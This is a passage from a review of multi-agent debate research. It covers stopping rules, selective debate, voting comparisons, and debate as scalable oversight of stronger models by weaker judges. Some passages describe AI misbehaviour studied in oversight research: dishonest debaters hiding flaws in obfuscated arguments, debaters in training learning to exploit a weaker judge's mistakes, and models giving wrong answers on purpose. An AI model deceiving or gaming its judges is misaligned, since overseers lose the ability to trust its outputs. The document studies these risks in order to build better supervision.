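Debates among peers often stop on consensus instead. The program compares the agents' final answers, which takes no model call. Hu, Tan and colleagues use this rule with seven copies of a model that first answer independently and then exchange answers up to ten times, for a maximum of 77 calls. If all seven agree after the first exchange, the debate ends after 14 calls. Otherwise it continues until they agree or reach the cap, and a majority vote decides if they still disagree. Their program doesn't check for agreement before the first exchange.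 If it did, a question on which all seven agreed from the start would take only seven calls.

Whether consensus is a good reason to stop depends on how often unanimous answers are right. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, sampled three independent answers to each of 300 MuSiQue questions, which require combining several facts. When all three of Llama 3.1 8B's answers agreed, they were right only 52% of the time. Debate on those questions scored 51%. For a second small model, Ministral 3 8B, the figures were 74% and 70%. Stopping at unanimity would have left many errors uncorrected, but debating those questions didn't reduce the total number of errors.

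Hu, Tan and colleagues also developed a statistical test for whether further rounds still change anything. For each question in a dataset, the program counts how many of the seven agents are right. Call this number *S*. After a few exchanges, *S* is usually 0 or 7, because the agents have converged. To describe these two peaks, the program fits a mixture of two distributions after every round:

*S* ~ *w* · BB(7, α₁, β₁) + (1 − *w*) · BB(7, α₂, β₂)

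BB is the beta-binomial distribution. It describes the number of successes in seven attempts when the chance of success varies from question to question, and α and β set how it varies. The weight *w* is the share of questions that belong to the first peak. The fit gives a curve *F*ₜ(*x*), the estimated share of questions on which an agent's chance of being right in round *t* is at most *x*. The program then finds the largest vertical gap between this curve and the previous round's:

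*D*ₜ = max |*F*ₜ(*x*) − *F*ₜ₋₁(*x*)|

This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. When it stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row, the debate stops.

Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, the test stopped debates after two to eight exchanges, 5.1 on average. Compared with running all ten exchanges, accuracy fell by 0.34 points on average and by 1.03 at most. With seven agents, stopping early saves about 34 of the 77 calls per question, if no debate has already ended in consensus.

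Ten exchanges is a high limit to compare against, though. Hu, Tan and colleagues also compared the test with a fixed limit of three on Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the test, debates ran for four to eight exchanges across the six datasets and scored 0.03 to 0.61 points higher, far less than the uncertainty in the scores. The fixed limit was therefore about as accurate and used fewer exchanges on every dataset, although the paper describes the adaptive method as using fewer rounds.

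Because *S* counts how many agents are right, the test also needs the correct answers, so it can't be used to decide when to stop on a new question. A designer can still use it to choose a cap by running debates on a labelled sample and noting when the distribution settles.

### Deciding whether to debate at all

A stopping rule can save calls only after a debate has begun. Selective systems first generate one or a few answers, and start a debate only if there are signs that it would help.

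A rule called DOWN starts a debate only when the model's confidence score is below a threshold. Fan and colleagues tested it at 0.8, the value its developers had found most effective. DOWN averaged 82.3% over six tasks, compared with 81.1% for a single answer and 84.7% for debating every question. The model was often highly confident in its wrong answers. A threshold tuned to these tasks might have done better, but tuning requires labelled questions.

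Fan and colleagues' own system, iMAD, decides whether to debate based on how the model argues. One agent answers the question, has to argue against its answer, and then makes a final choice with confidence scores. A program extracts 41 features from the question and the response, including the confidence scores, the number of hedging words such as "maybe" and the complexity of the sentences. A small neural network uses these features to make the decision. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets that they didn't use for testing.

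| Task | Questions debated (%) | Single answer (%) | Debate on every question (%) | iMAD (%) | Tokens saved by iMAD against full debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 13.5 | 76.6 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 68 |
| MMLU | 7.5 | 86.8 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 70 |
| GSM8K | 21.9 | 71.3 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 70 |
| OKVQA (images) | 4.4 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 67 |
| VQA-v2 (images) | 7.2 | 77.5 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 60 |
| ScienceQA (images) | 10.1 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 90.8 | 57 |

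A question that skips the debate takes one call. One that goes to debate takes between 4 and 17, including the first answer.

On five tasks, iMAD scored within 1.4 points of full debate and used less than half the tokens. On GSM8K, it scored 8.4 points higher because it avoided harmful debates. Debating every GSM8K question corrected 19.1% of the answers and changed 14.0% from right to wrong, while iMAD corrected 16.2% and changed 2.7% from right to wrong. Most of this advantage depends on the self-critique in the first prompt, without which iMAD's GSM8K score fell to 77.6%.

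The GSM8K result needs replication. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 71.3% with a single answer, whereas the 23 mostly small models tested by Ferreira and colleagues averaged 87.9%. An unusually low starting score leaves more errors for a selective debate to correct.

Confidence can also be measured from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes LASE, a system in which a leader answers first and only the tokens that make up its final answer are checked. If the least likely of these tokens falls below a probability threshold, or if the model's uncertainty at any of them, measured as entropy, is too high, the leader consults one peer at a time, first a critic, then a supporter and optionally an expert. It revises its answer after each and stops as soon as the signal shows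 enough confidence. A confident first answer takes one call, and consulting both the critic and the supporter takes five. Yoa and colleagues report higher accuracy than their baselines on every task, using about 1.3 times the tokens of a single agent. The method only works with models that expose token probabilities.

They also derive a lower bound on the gain over the leader alone:

gain ≥ P(uncertain) × ρ × δ

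Here ρ is the chance that at least one consulted peer has the right answer when the leader is uncertain, and δ is how much the leader's chance of being right rises when it sees that answer. If the leader is uncertain on 20% of questions, with ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, accuracy rises by at least two percentage points. The bound assumes that consulting peers does no harm on average when none of them is right.

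The experiment by Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi shows how hard it is to find the questions where debate would help. They used disagreement among three independent answers to identify these questions. The debate had two agents, three rounds and a moderator, for a total of seven calls. Every method could generate up to 960 tokens per question, but debate used much more of this allowance on MuSiQue than voting did. The following results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

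| First three answers | Questions | Vote (%) | Debate (%) | Wrong answers corrected by debate | Right answers spoiled by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 52 | 51 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 43 | 40 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 35 | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differed, debate corrected 16 and spoiled only 2. When the answers were unanimous or split two to one, the corrections and the damage nearly cancelled out. Three-way disagreement therefore identified questions on which debate was safe, but 31 of the 47 questions that debate could have corrected were in the other two groups. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi state that 66% of the correctable cases were unanimous and wrong, but their breakdown gives 17 of 47, or 36%. The 66% figure is correct only if it includes the two-to-one splits.

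Debating only the questions with three different answers took an average of 4.7 calls per question, compared with seven for debating every question. Accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 43.7% for debating every question and 40.3% for voting. On Ministral, the same rule scored 50.7% with an average of 5.2 calls, while voting scored 49.0% with three. The gains over the best fixed method were 1.3 and 1.7 points, and neither was statistically significant. Choosing perfectly between voting and debate on each question would have scored 56.0% on the first model and 58.0% on Ministral. Also using the lengths of the question and its context to decide when to debate didn't help.

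Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi also tried self-critique on the 127 unanimous questions. They asked Llama to name a reason its answer might be wrong and then to keep or change the answer. It changed all 127, so its response didn't show which questions needed a debate. The wording of the prompt may have caused this. iMAD uses the style of the critique as well as the final choice. On MedQA, a debate would have corrected the answers to 11.9% of the questions. iMAD debated only 13.5% of the questions, and these included more than half of the correctable ones (7.1% of all questions). That is a much better hit rate, but iMAD used a stronger model and different tasks, and nobody has yet compared the two signals on the same questions.

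## Stronger debaters before a weaker judge

When debate is used to supervise AI systems rather than to improve an answer, the debaters are more capable than the judge or know something it doesn't. Their exchange is meant to help the judge reach the right verdict on work it could not do itself. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. Developers train models partly on ratings from people or other models, and those ratings become unreliable when the raters can no longer tell good work from bad. If debate makes a weak judge's verdicts more accurate, developers could train on those verdicts instead.

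The experiments therefore measure how often the judge is right. They compare its accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when deciding alone and after consultancy, where one model argues without an opponent. Few directly report another baseline, which is to accept the stronger model's own answer.

### Why a lie might lose, and how it might win

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, a person asks where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The person only has to judge this last disputed point, not compare every destination. A false answer should lose because the opponent can steer the debate to the answer's weakest part. In an analogy from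 complexity theory, a judge who can check a written solution in a reasonable time can verify answers to problems in the class NP. With enough turns and two perfect debaters who have unlimited computing power, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe to be much larger. In a small experiment, two agents argued about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels to a classifier. With six pixels revealed, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

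The main theoretical objection is that a dishonest debater can hide the flaw in an argument. It splits an easy question into many difficult subclaims, at least one of them false, so that neither side can find the false one. The honest debater may know that something is wrong but can't show the judge where. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it had come up in experiments. One earlier remedy requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For a large program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

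*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what the honest debater has to do. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, only has to assign each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't reliably show that any of Bob's doubts is misplaced, and Bob wins. The paper proves that Bob can do this on average with about as much computation as Alice uses.

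The drawback is that some correct arguments lose. Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, and Bob gives each a probability of 99%. If errors are independent, the chance that every step holds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alice is therefore guaranteed to win with a true claim only if she has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. A programmer could meet this condition with many overlapping tests, none of which has to be conclusive. Without a stable argument, the method rejects the claim even if it is true. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

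### When only the debaters can read the story

The simplest way to make a judge weaker than the debaters is to withhold information from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Each question came with the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story and each defended one answer for three rounds, while the judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. Transcripts were limited to 900 words in both debate and consultancy.

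| Judge | No help (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) | Judge reads the story (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | 89 or more |

The 89% comes from annotators in earlier work. Khan and colleagues didn't test people who had read the story, but they expect the true figure for their questions to be at least that high.

Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, either by using stronger models or by having a model write up to 32 drafts of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. Persuasive skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. But judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This matters for training because a model trained to win debates will become more persuasive.

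Much of the benefit may come from the quotations, though. The model judge was considerably more accurate when the debaters could only quote the story than when they could both quote and argue. Its accuracy fell when they could argue but not use verified quotations, because it is easier to lie about a story the judge can't read. The usefulness of finding relevant passages in a hidden text isn't evidence that an exchange of arguments helps a judge who can already see everything.

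The model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 became clearly less accurate when debates went on longer. Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds. Debate also used more compute than consultancy, although the word limit equalized how much the judge read. The main experiments used 16 drafts per argument, so two debaters wrote 96 drafts over three rounds, twice as many as a consultant.

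### Weaker judges with nothing hidden

A model more capable than its supervisor will usually differ from it in skill as well as in what it has read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore used nine tasks with 128 questions each in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They hid an article from the judge in three tasks and hid nothing in the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. On the text tasks, the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

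Debate beat consultancy throughout. How it compared with a judge working alone depended on whether the task involved an article the judge couldn't see. When it did, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy, and its effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate after a debate than on their own. Gemma may have been too weak to follow the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and needed their arguments less. On the image task, debate and the unaided judge did not differ significantly in accuracy.

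Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Kenton and colleagues suspect the judges were at a disadvantage because developers tune models to answer questions directly but rarely to judge debates. Training the judges for the task might change the result.

### Consultants who choose their own answer

In both experiments the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%, however capable the consultant is. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. The setup also differs from ordinary use, in which people ask a model for its best answer.

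Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the model choose its own side and training it to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues tested this without the training, by keeping only the consultancies in which the model defended the answer it would have given anyway. Those answers were right 88% of the time on the tasks with a hidden article, 84% on the other text tasks and 71% on images, so a judge who always believed the model would have had the same accuracy.

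They did the same for debate, by treating the debater who defended the model's preferred answer as the protagonist. With an opponent present, the judges were much better at noticing when the preferred answer was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting it when it was right. The overall effect depends on how often the model is right. If that share is *p*,

judge's accuracy = *p* × accuracy when the model is right + (1 − *p*) × accuracy when the model is wrong.

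At *p* = 0.84, debate must gain 0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25 points on the model's wrong answers for each point it loses on the right ones to break even on accuracy. At *p* = 0.88, it must gain 7.3. Open consultancy did give higher accuracy than open debate on the tasks with a hidden article. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, and the weaker judges did better with open consultancy. A developer might still prefer debate for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

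People face the same trade-off. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always correct. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

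### A proposer, a critic and a judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both debaters take the side they believe. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic running on the same model reads the solution and decides whether it agrees. They then write two speeches each, simultaneously in each round. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the speeches, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution with no critic. In two shorter versions, the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution with the critic's first assessment.

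The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The experimenters could check every verdict against hidden tests for the programming problems and the exact target grids for the puzzles.

They scored the judges by macro-F1 rather than accuracy. For each label, *P* is the share of solutions given the label that deserve it, and *R* is the share of solutions deserving the label that receive it. The F1 score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Macro-F1 penalizes a judge that approves everything. If 74% of the solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 42.5%, the average of 85% for "correct" and 0% for "incorrect".

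| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone, debater / judge (%) | Gain from full debate (points) | Gain from one critique (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 | −1.6 |
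| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Gains from full debate are measured against open consultancy, and gains from one critique are measured against the solution alone. The first three pairings clearly improved. The first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 under a simpler judge prompt, so the gains from full debate range from about 7 to 16 points. The last two pairings showed no detectable gain, although the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

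In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and hardly changed its rejection rate for correct ones. A proposer's unopposed defence tended to make judges more willing to approve any solution, whereas a critic could point to an input on which the program failed or an example grid that the rule didn't fit. When it saw only the solution, Opus 4.5 instead rejected too many correct ones. Adding a critique raised its approval rate by 33.3 points for correct solutions, but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones.

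### When the critic is useful

The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairings improved. On code, Qwen3.5-122B outscored its judge by 8.5 points and gpt-oss-120B outscored its judge by 8.7, but only the pairing with Qwen3.5-122B gained from debate. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than writing them, so that isn't enough to produce a gain either.

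Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions. One is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge that sees only the solution. This was true in the three successful pairings. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the last pairing was only 0.7 points better, so neither could help its judge much.

The judge also has to check what the critic says. To measure this, Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts and noted whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, judges did so in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 82% after a consultancy and 31% after a debate. With the shorter versions, its rate fell from 67% with the solution alone to 16% with a critique added. Qwen3-4B also checked less when a critic took part,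 and both judges tended to summarize the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule. A designer can still test both conditions with little compute on a sample of problems with known answers before running debates.

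For the first pairing, Elasky and colleagues kept the same solutions and speeches but reran the judging with a stronger judge and a simpler prompt. The simpler prompt didn't tell the judge to distrust the proposer's defence or to work through an example before deciding. The scores are macro-F1.

| Judge | Prompt | Solution only | Open consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
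| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

With the stronger judge, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because consultancy improved. The scores with a critic barely changed in any of the four set-ups. In all three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, which suggests that the judge mostly adopted the critic's assessment.

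If the critic is trustworthy, a developer could use its agreement or disagreement directly and leave out the judge. The judge is there because the critic might be mistaken or dishonest. These critics were free to say what they believed, so the experiment doesn't test how well the judge would resist a critic that was trying to mislead it.

### One critique in place of a debate

The speeches after the first critique made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with one critique as with the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. If every step takes one call, the short version needs three calls (solution, critique and verdict), while the full debate needs seven.

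Elasky and colleagues also tested whether debate beat consultancy only because it used more computation. They gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. Compared with one consultant, macro-F1 rose by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points with Qwen3.5-35B as judge and fell by 5.6 with Qwen3-4B. Adding a second consultant is therefore no substitute for adding a critic. However, this control doesn't have the judge evaluate the same solution several times. With the seven calls of a full debate, the proposer could write one solution and the judge could give six independent verdicts on it, combined by majority vote. Khan and colleagues found that taking the majority of three verdicts after a debate made their model judge about four points more accurate.

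A developer who trusts the stronger 122B model could start with a simpler setup, using it as the judge with only the solution to read. This scores 80.1 under the original prompt. It achieves 14.0 of the 18.5 points that the weaker judge gains from the 122B model's critique, with two calls instead of three.

Rebuttals might still be useful for training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews the first results of this kind. Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that training models to debate copies of themselves made judges more accurate. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

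### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) measured how a debate changes a judge's existing opinion. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Judges picked a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The five experiments with people had 507 participants in total, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the subject.

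| Judge | Correct before debate (%) | Correct after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant, and Gemma's was a large loss. People scored about the same before consultancy (51.3%) as after it (48.8%). The consultancy group began ten points higher than the debate group, so the final scores are closer together than the gains suggest. The 57.6% score is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

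The table doesn't compare people and models fairly, because most of the models had much less to learn from the debate. In another test, the researchers told model judges to hold a true or a false belief about the subject, which lowered their initial accuracy to 50–54%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 9.9, while three other proprietary models showed no significant change. Some models can therefore correct themselves after a debate, although being told to believe something may differ from believing it.

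Groups of judges did better by voting than by discussing. A majority vote on people's verdicts after the debate was 62.5% accurate, compared with 43.1% for a vote on their earlier opinions. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. In groups that talked before a final decision, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. But discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

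### Consultants who try to agree

If a weak judge has trouble deciding between two sophisticated arguments, the stronger models could try to settle their disagreement first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), using pairs of different models as consultants. On each turn, a consultant identifies the point their disagreement depends on, updates its confidence, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives the final answer.

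The test used 620 expert-level questions on which the two consultants initially disagreed and exactly one consultant was right. Two weak models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, were the judges. In the debate condition, neither consultant could change its answer.

| Consultants | Judge alone (%) | Two independent consultants (%) | Debate (%) | Cooperation (%) | Stronger consultant alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
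| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Average | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Since one of the two answers was always right, picking a consultant at random would score 50%. Debate did no better than that on average. Cooperation did better, but always believing the stronger consultant would have scored slightly higher. Only the second pair scored higher by cooperating than its stronger member did alone.

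To test how the judge's ability affected the result, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge for the first pair of consultants and ranked the three judges by their unaided accuracy on each dataset. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. Cooperation helps a weak judge because it leaves very little to decide. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini almost always accepted their shared answer.

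The same mechanism makes the method risky, because the judge will probably accept a wrong answer if the consultants agree on it. Jiang and colleagues assume that both consultants are honest, but Irving and colleagues proposed using an opponent because the supervisor might not be able to rely on that honesty.

### Why judged debate and voting need separate tests

Results from judged debate don't show whether debate among peers can beat a vote, because most of these experiments don't change the debaters' answers. Qwen3.5-122B solves 73.7% of the programming problems whether its judge labels the solutions well or badly. The 14-point gain in macro-F1 is an improvement in the labels, and it leads to more correct answers only if someone acts on them, for instance by asking for another attempt or by having a judge choose among several agents' answers. When experimenters assign opposite answers to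 two debaters, a vote between them also can't pick a winner.

Voting beat peer debate in the GPT-3.5 re-test, but this is not evidence against debate as a form of supervision. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a strong model makes the same mistake in seven of nine attempts, or gives a wrong answer on purpose, voting selects the wrong answer. A critic that exposes the flaw could still help a weak judge reject that answer.

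A direct test would show a weak judge either a debate between strong models or a tally of the same models' independent answers, using the same number of calls for each. Jiang and colleagues come closest with their two independent consultants, but the consultants always disagree, so their tally is always one to one.

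## Five agents vote with and without debating

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares debate with a majority vote on the debaters' first answers. Five copies of a model answered each question, and a program took a majority vote. The agents then debated, starting from those answers, and the program took a second vote. Any systematic difference between the two votes comes from the exchange of messages. The paper also gives a mathematical argument for why the exchange should add little.

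### The vote inside the debate

The main experiments used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The vote takes five calls. Choi and colleagues count only the exchanges after the first answers as rounds, so their two-round debate takes 15 calls and their five-round debate takes 30. In each exchange, every agent reads all five latest answers, including its own. A two-round debate therefore uses as many tokens as 15 + 50r independent samples, where r is the answer's share of a sample's tokens. At r = 0.6 that is 45 samples, compared with five for the vote, so even a tie is a poor result for debating.

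Five of the seven benchmarks were arithmetic expressions, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and two MMLU subjects (professional medicine and formal logic). The other two were HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and HH-RLHF, in which it picks the response that people rated as more helpful and less harmful. In the table, "debate" means two exchanges in which every agent reads what every other agent wrote.

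| Task (questions) | Qwen: single / vote / debate (%) | Llama: single / vote / debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 81.4 / 99.0 / 76.0 | 73.2 / 89.0 / 82.0 |
| GSM8K (300) | 87.1 / 94.0 / 88.7 | 73.9 / 87.3 / 79.3 |
| Professional medicine (272) | 78.7 / 79.4 / 80.5 | 74.4 / 82.0 / 78.7 |
| Formal logic (126) | 49.1 / 54.0 / 55.6 | 37.9 / 51.6 / 52.4 |
| HellaSwag (300) | 78.8 / 80.3 / 80.3 | 62.7 / 69.3 / 67.7 |
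| CommonsenseQA (300) | 81.5 / 83.0 / 85.7 | 67.7 / 78.0 / 72.7 |
| HH-RLHF (300) | 47.7 / 48.7 / 49.7 | 44.4 / 49.7 / 52.3 |
| Average | 72.0 / 76.9 / 73.8 | 62.0 / 72.4 / 69.3 |

On average, voting beat debate by about three points with each model. With Qwen, the whole difference came from arithmetic. Without that task, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. On the five multiple-choice tasks, debate led by 1.3 points with Qwen and trailed by 1.4 with Llama. Differences that small could easily be chance with this many questions. On HH-RLHF, neither model did better than guessing between the two responses.

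Voting works best when the agents' wrong answers differ. If three of five agents make different mistakes in a calculation and get different numbers, the right number can win with only two votes. In professional medicine, a single Qwen answer was right 78.7% of the time, and a vote of five was right 79.4% of the time. If every attempt at every question had an independent 78.7% chance of being right, the vote would have reached about 93%, so the copies must have been repeating most of their mistakes.

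### More exchanges and a central agent

Choi and colleagues also tested a sparse design, in which each agent reads only some of the other agents' answers, and a centralized one, in which one agent combines the others' answers and writes the updated response each round. The table below gives the averages over the seven tasks after two, three and five exchanges.

| Design | Qwen (%) | Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|
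| Everyone reads everyone | 73.8 / 71.1 / 70.5 | 69.3 / 67.9 / 67.6 |
| Sparse | 73.3 / 72.2 / 71.6 | 69.9 / 67.9 / 67.5 |
| Central agent | 65.5 / 66.1 / 66.7 | 60.9 / 60.5 / 56.7 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Without a central agent, accuracy fell as the debates went on. After five exchanges, the fully connected Qwen team did worse than a single agent while using 30 times as many calls.

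The centralized design scored below a single agent in every case. With Qwen, the losses were mainly in calculation, with accuracy after two exchanges at 43% on arithmetic and 73% on GSM8K. The centralized design did as well as the others on HellaSwag (81.0%) and CommonsenseQA (85.7%). A likely reason for the losses is that one faulty rewrite by the central agent can replace a correct majority answer, whereas a vote fails only if a wrong answer gets the most votes.

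Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a later experiment with the same two models, reported in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. They ran five agents on eight test sets for five rounds, counting the first answers as a round. Voting scored higher than debate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. On GSM8K, Qwen reached 90.8% by voting and 84.7% after debate. Debate did better with both models on formal logic and on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions.

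### How the program reads an answer

Which method scores higher can also depend on the code that extracts each agent's final answer. Choi and colleagues told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format. They then scored Qwen on GSM8K again using Du and colleagues' extraction method.

| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed answer format (%) | Earlier extraction method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 87.1 | 66.2 |
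| Vote of five | 94.0 | 67.0 |
| Debate, two exchanges | 88.7 | 75.3 |

Debate trails the vote by five points in one column and leads by eight in the other. Extraction errors probably hurt the vote more because they are more common in first answers. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (*Who Convinced Whom?*, 2026) also found unreadable answers most often in the first round, and warn that counting them as wrong biases the comparison against voting. This bias might help explain why the vote scored much lower in the 2023 experiments than in the GPT-3.5 re-test, but nobody has rescored the original GPT-3.5 answers to check.

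### Larger models, personas and summaries

The results were similar with more capable models. Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K by voting and at best 94.0% by debating. On HellaSwag, both methods reached 86.7%. A single copy scored 75.7% on GSM8K, below the 87.1% that the smaller 7B model scored, so formatting or the limit of 512 tokens per answer may have affected this baseline. With three copies of GPT-4, voting and a debate with one exchange scored within one point of each other on all four tasks tested.

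Choi and colleagues' "heterogeneous" teams had different personas but all ran on Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, a team of a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist, a programmer and a general assistant scored 93.7% by voting and at most 89.0% by debating. On professional medicine, a team with medical and technical personas scored higher by debating (84.2%) than by voting (82.4%), a difference of five questions. The experiment does not show how teams built from different models perform. The 80 mixed teams of Ferreira and colleagues are better evidence for that.

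The agents summarized 30 news articles, and summaries can't be put to a simple vote. Choi and colleagues measured how many words the best agent's summary shared with a reference summary. This ROUGE-1 score was 0.276 for the best single agent and 0.269, 0.277 and 0.283 after one, two and three exchanges. The researchers considered these scores roughly constant, but word overlap is a crude measure of quality and the sample is small.

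### Belief as a set of counts

To explain the results, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a count for each possible answer. If an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6.

To answer, the agent first draws a set of probabilities at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which is centred on each answer's share of the counts and is narrower when there are more counts. It then draws an answer using those probabilities. The two draws together represent the model's uncertainty and the randomness in its choice of words. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of a right answer is the belief, 0.6.

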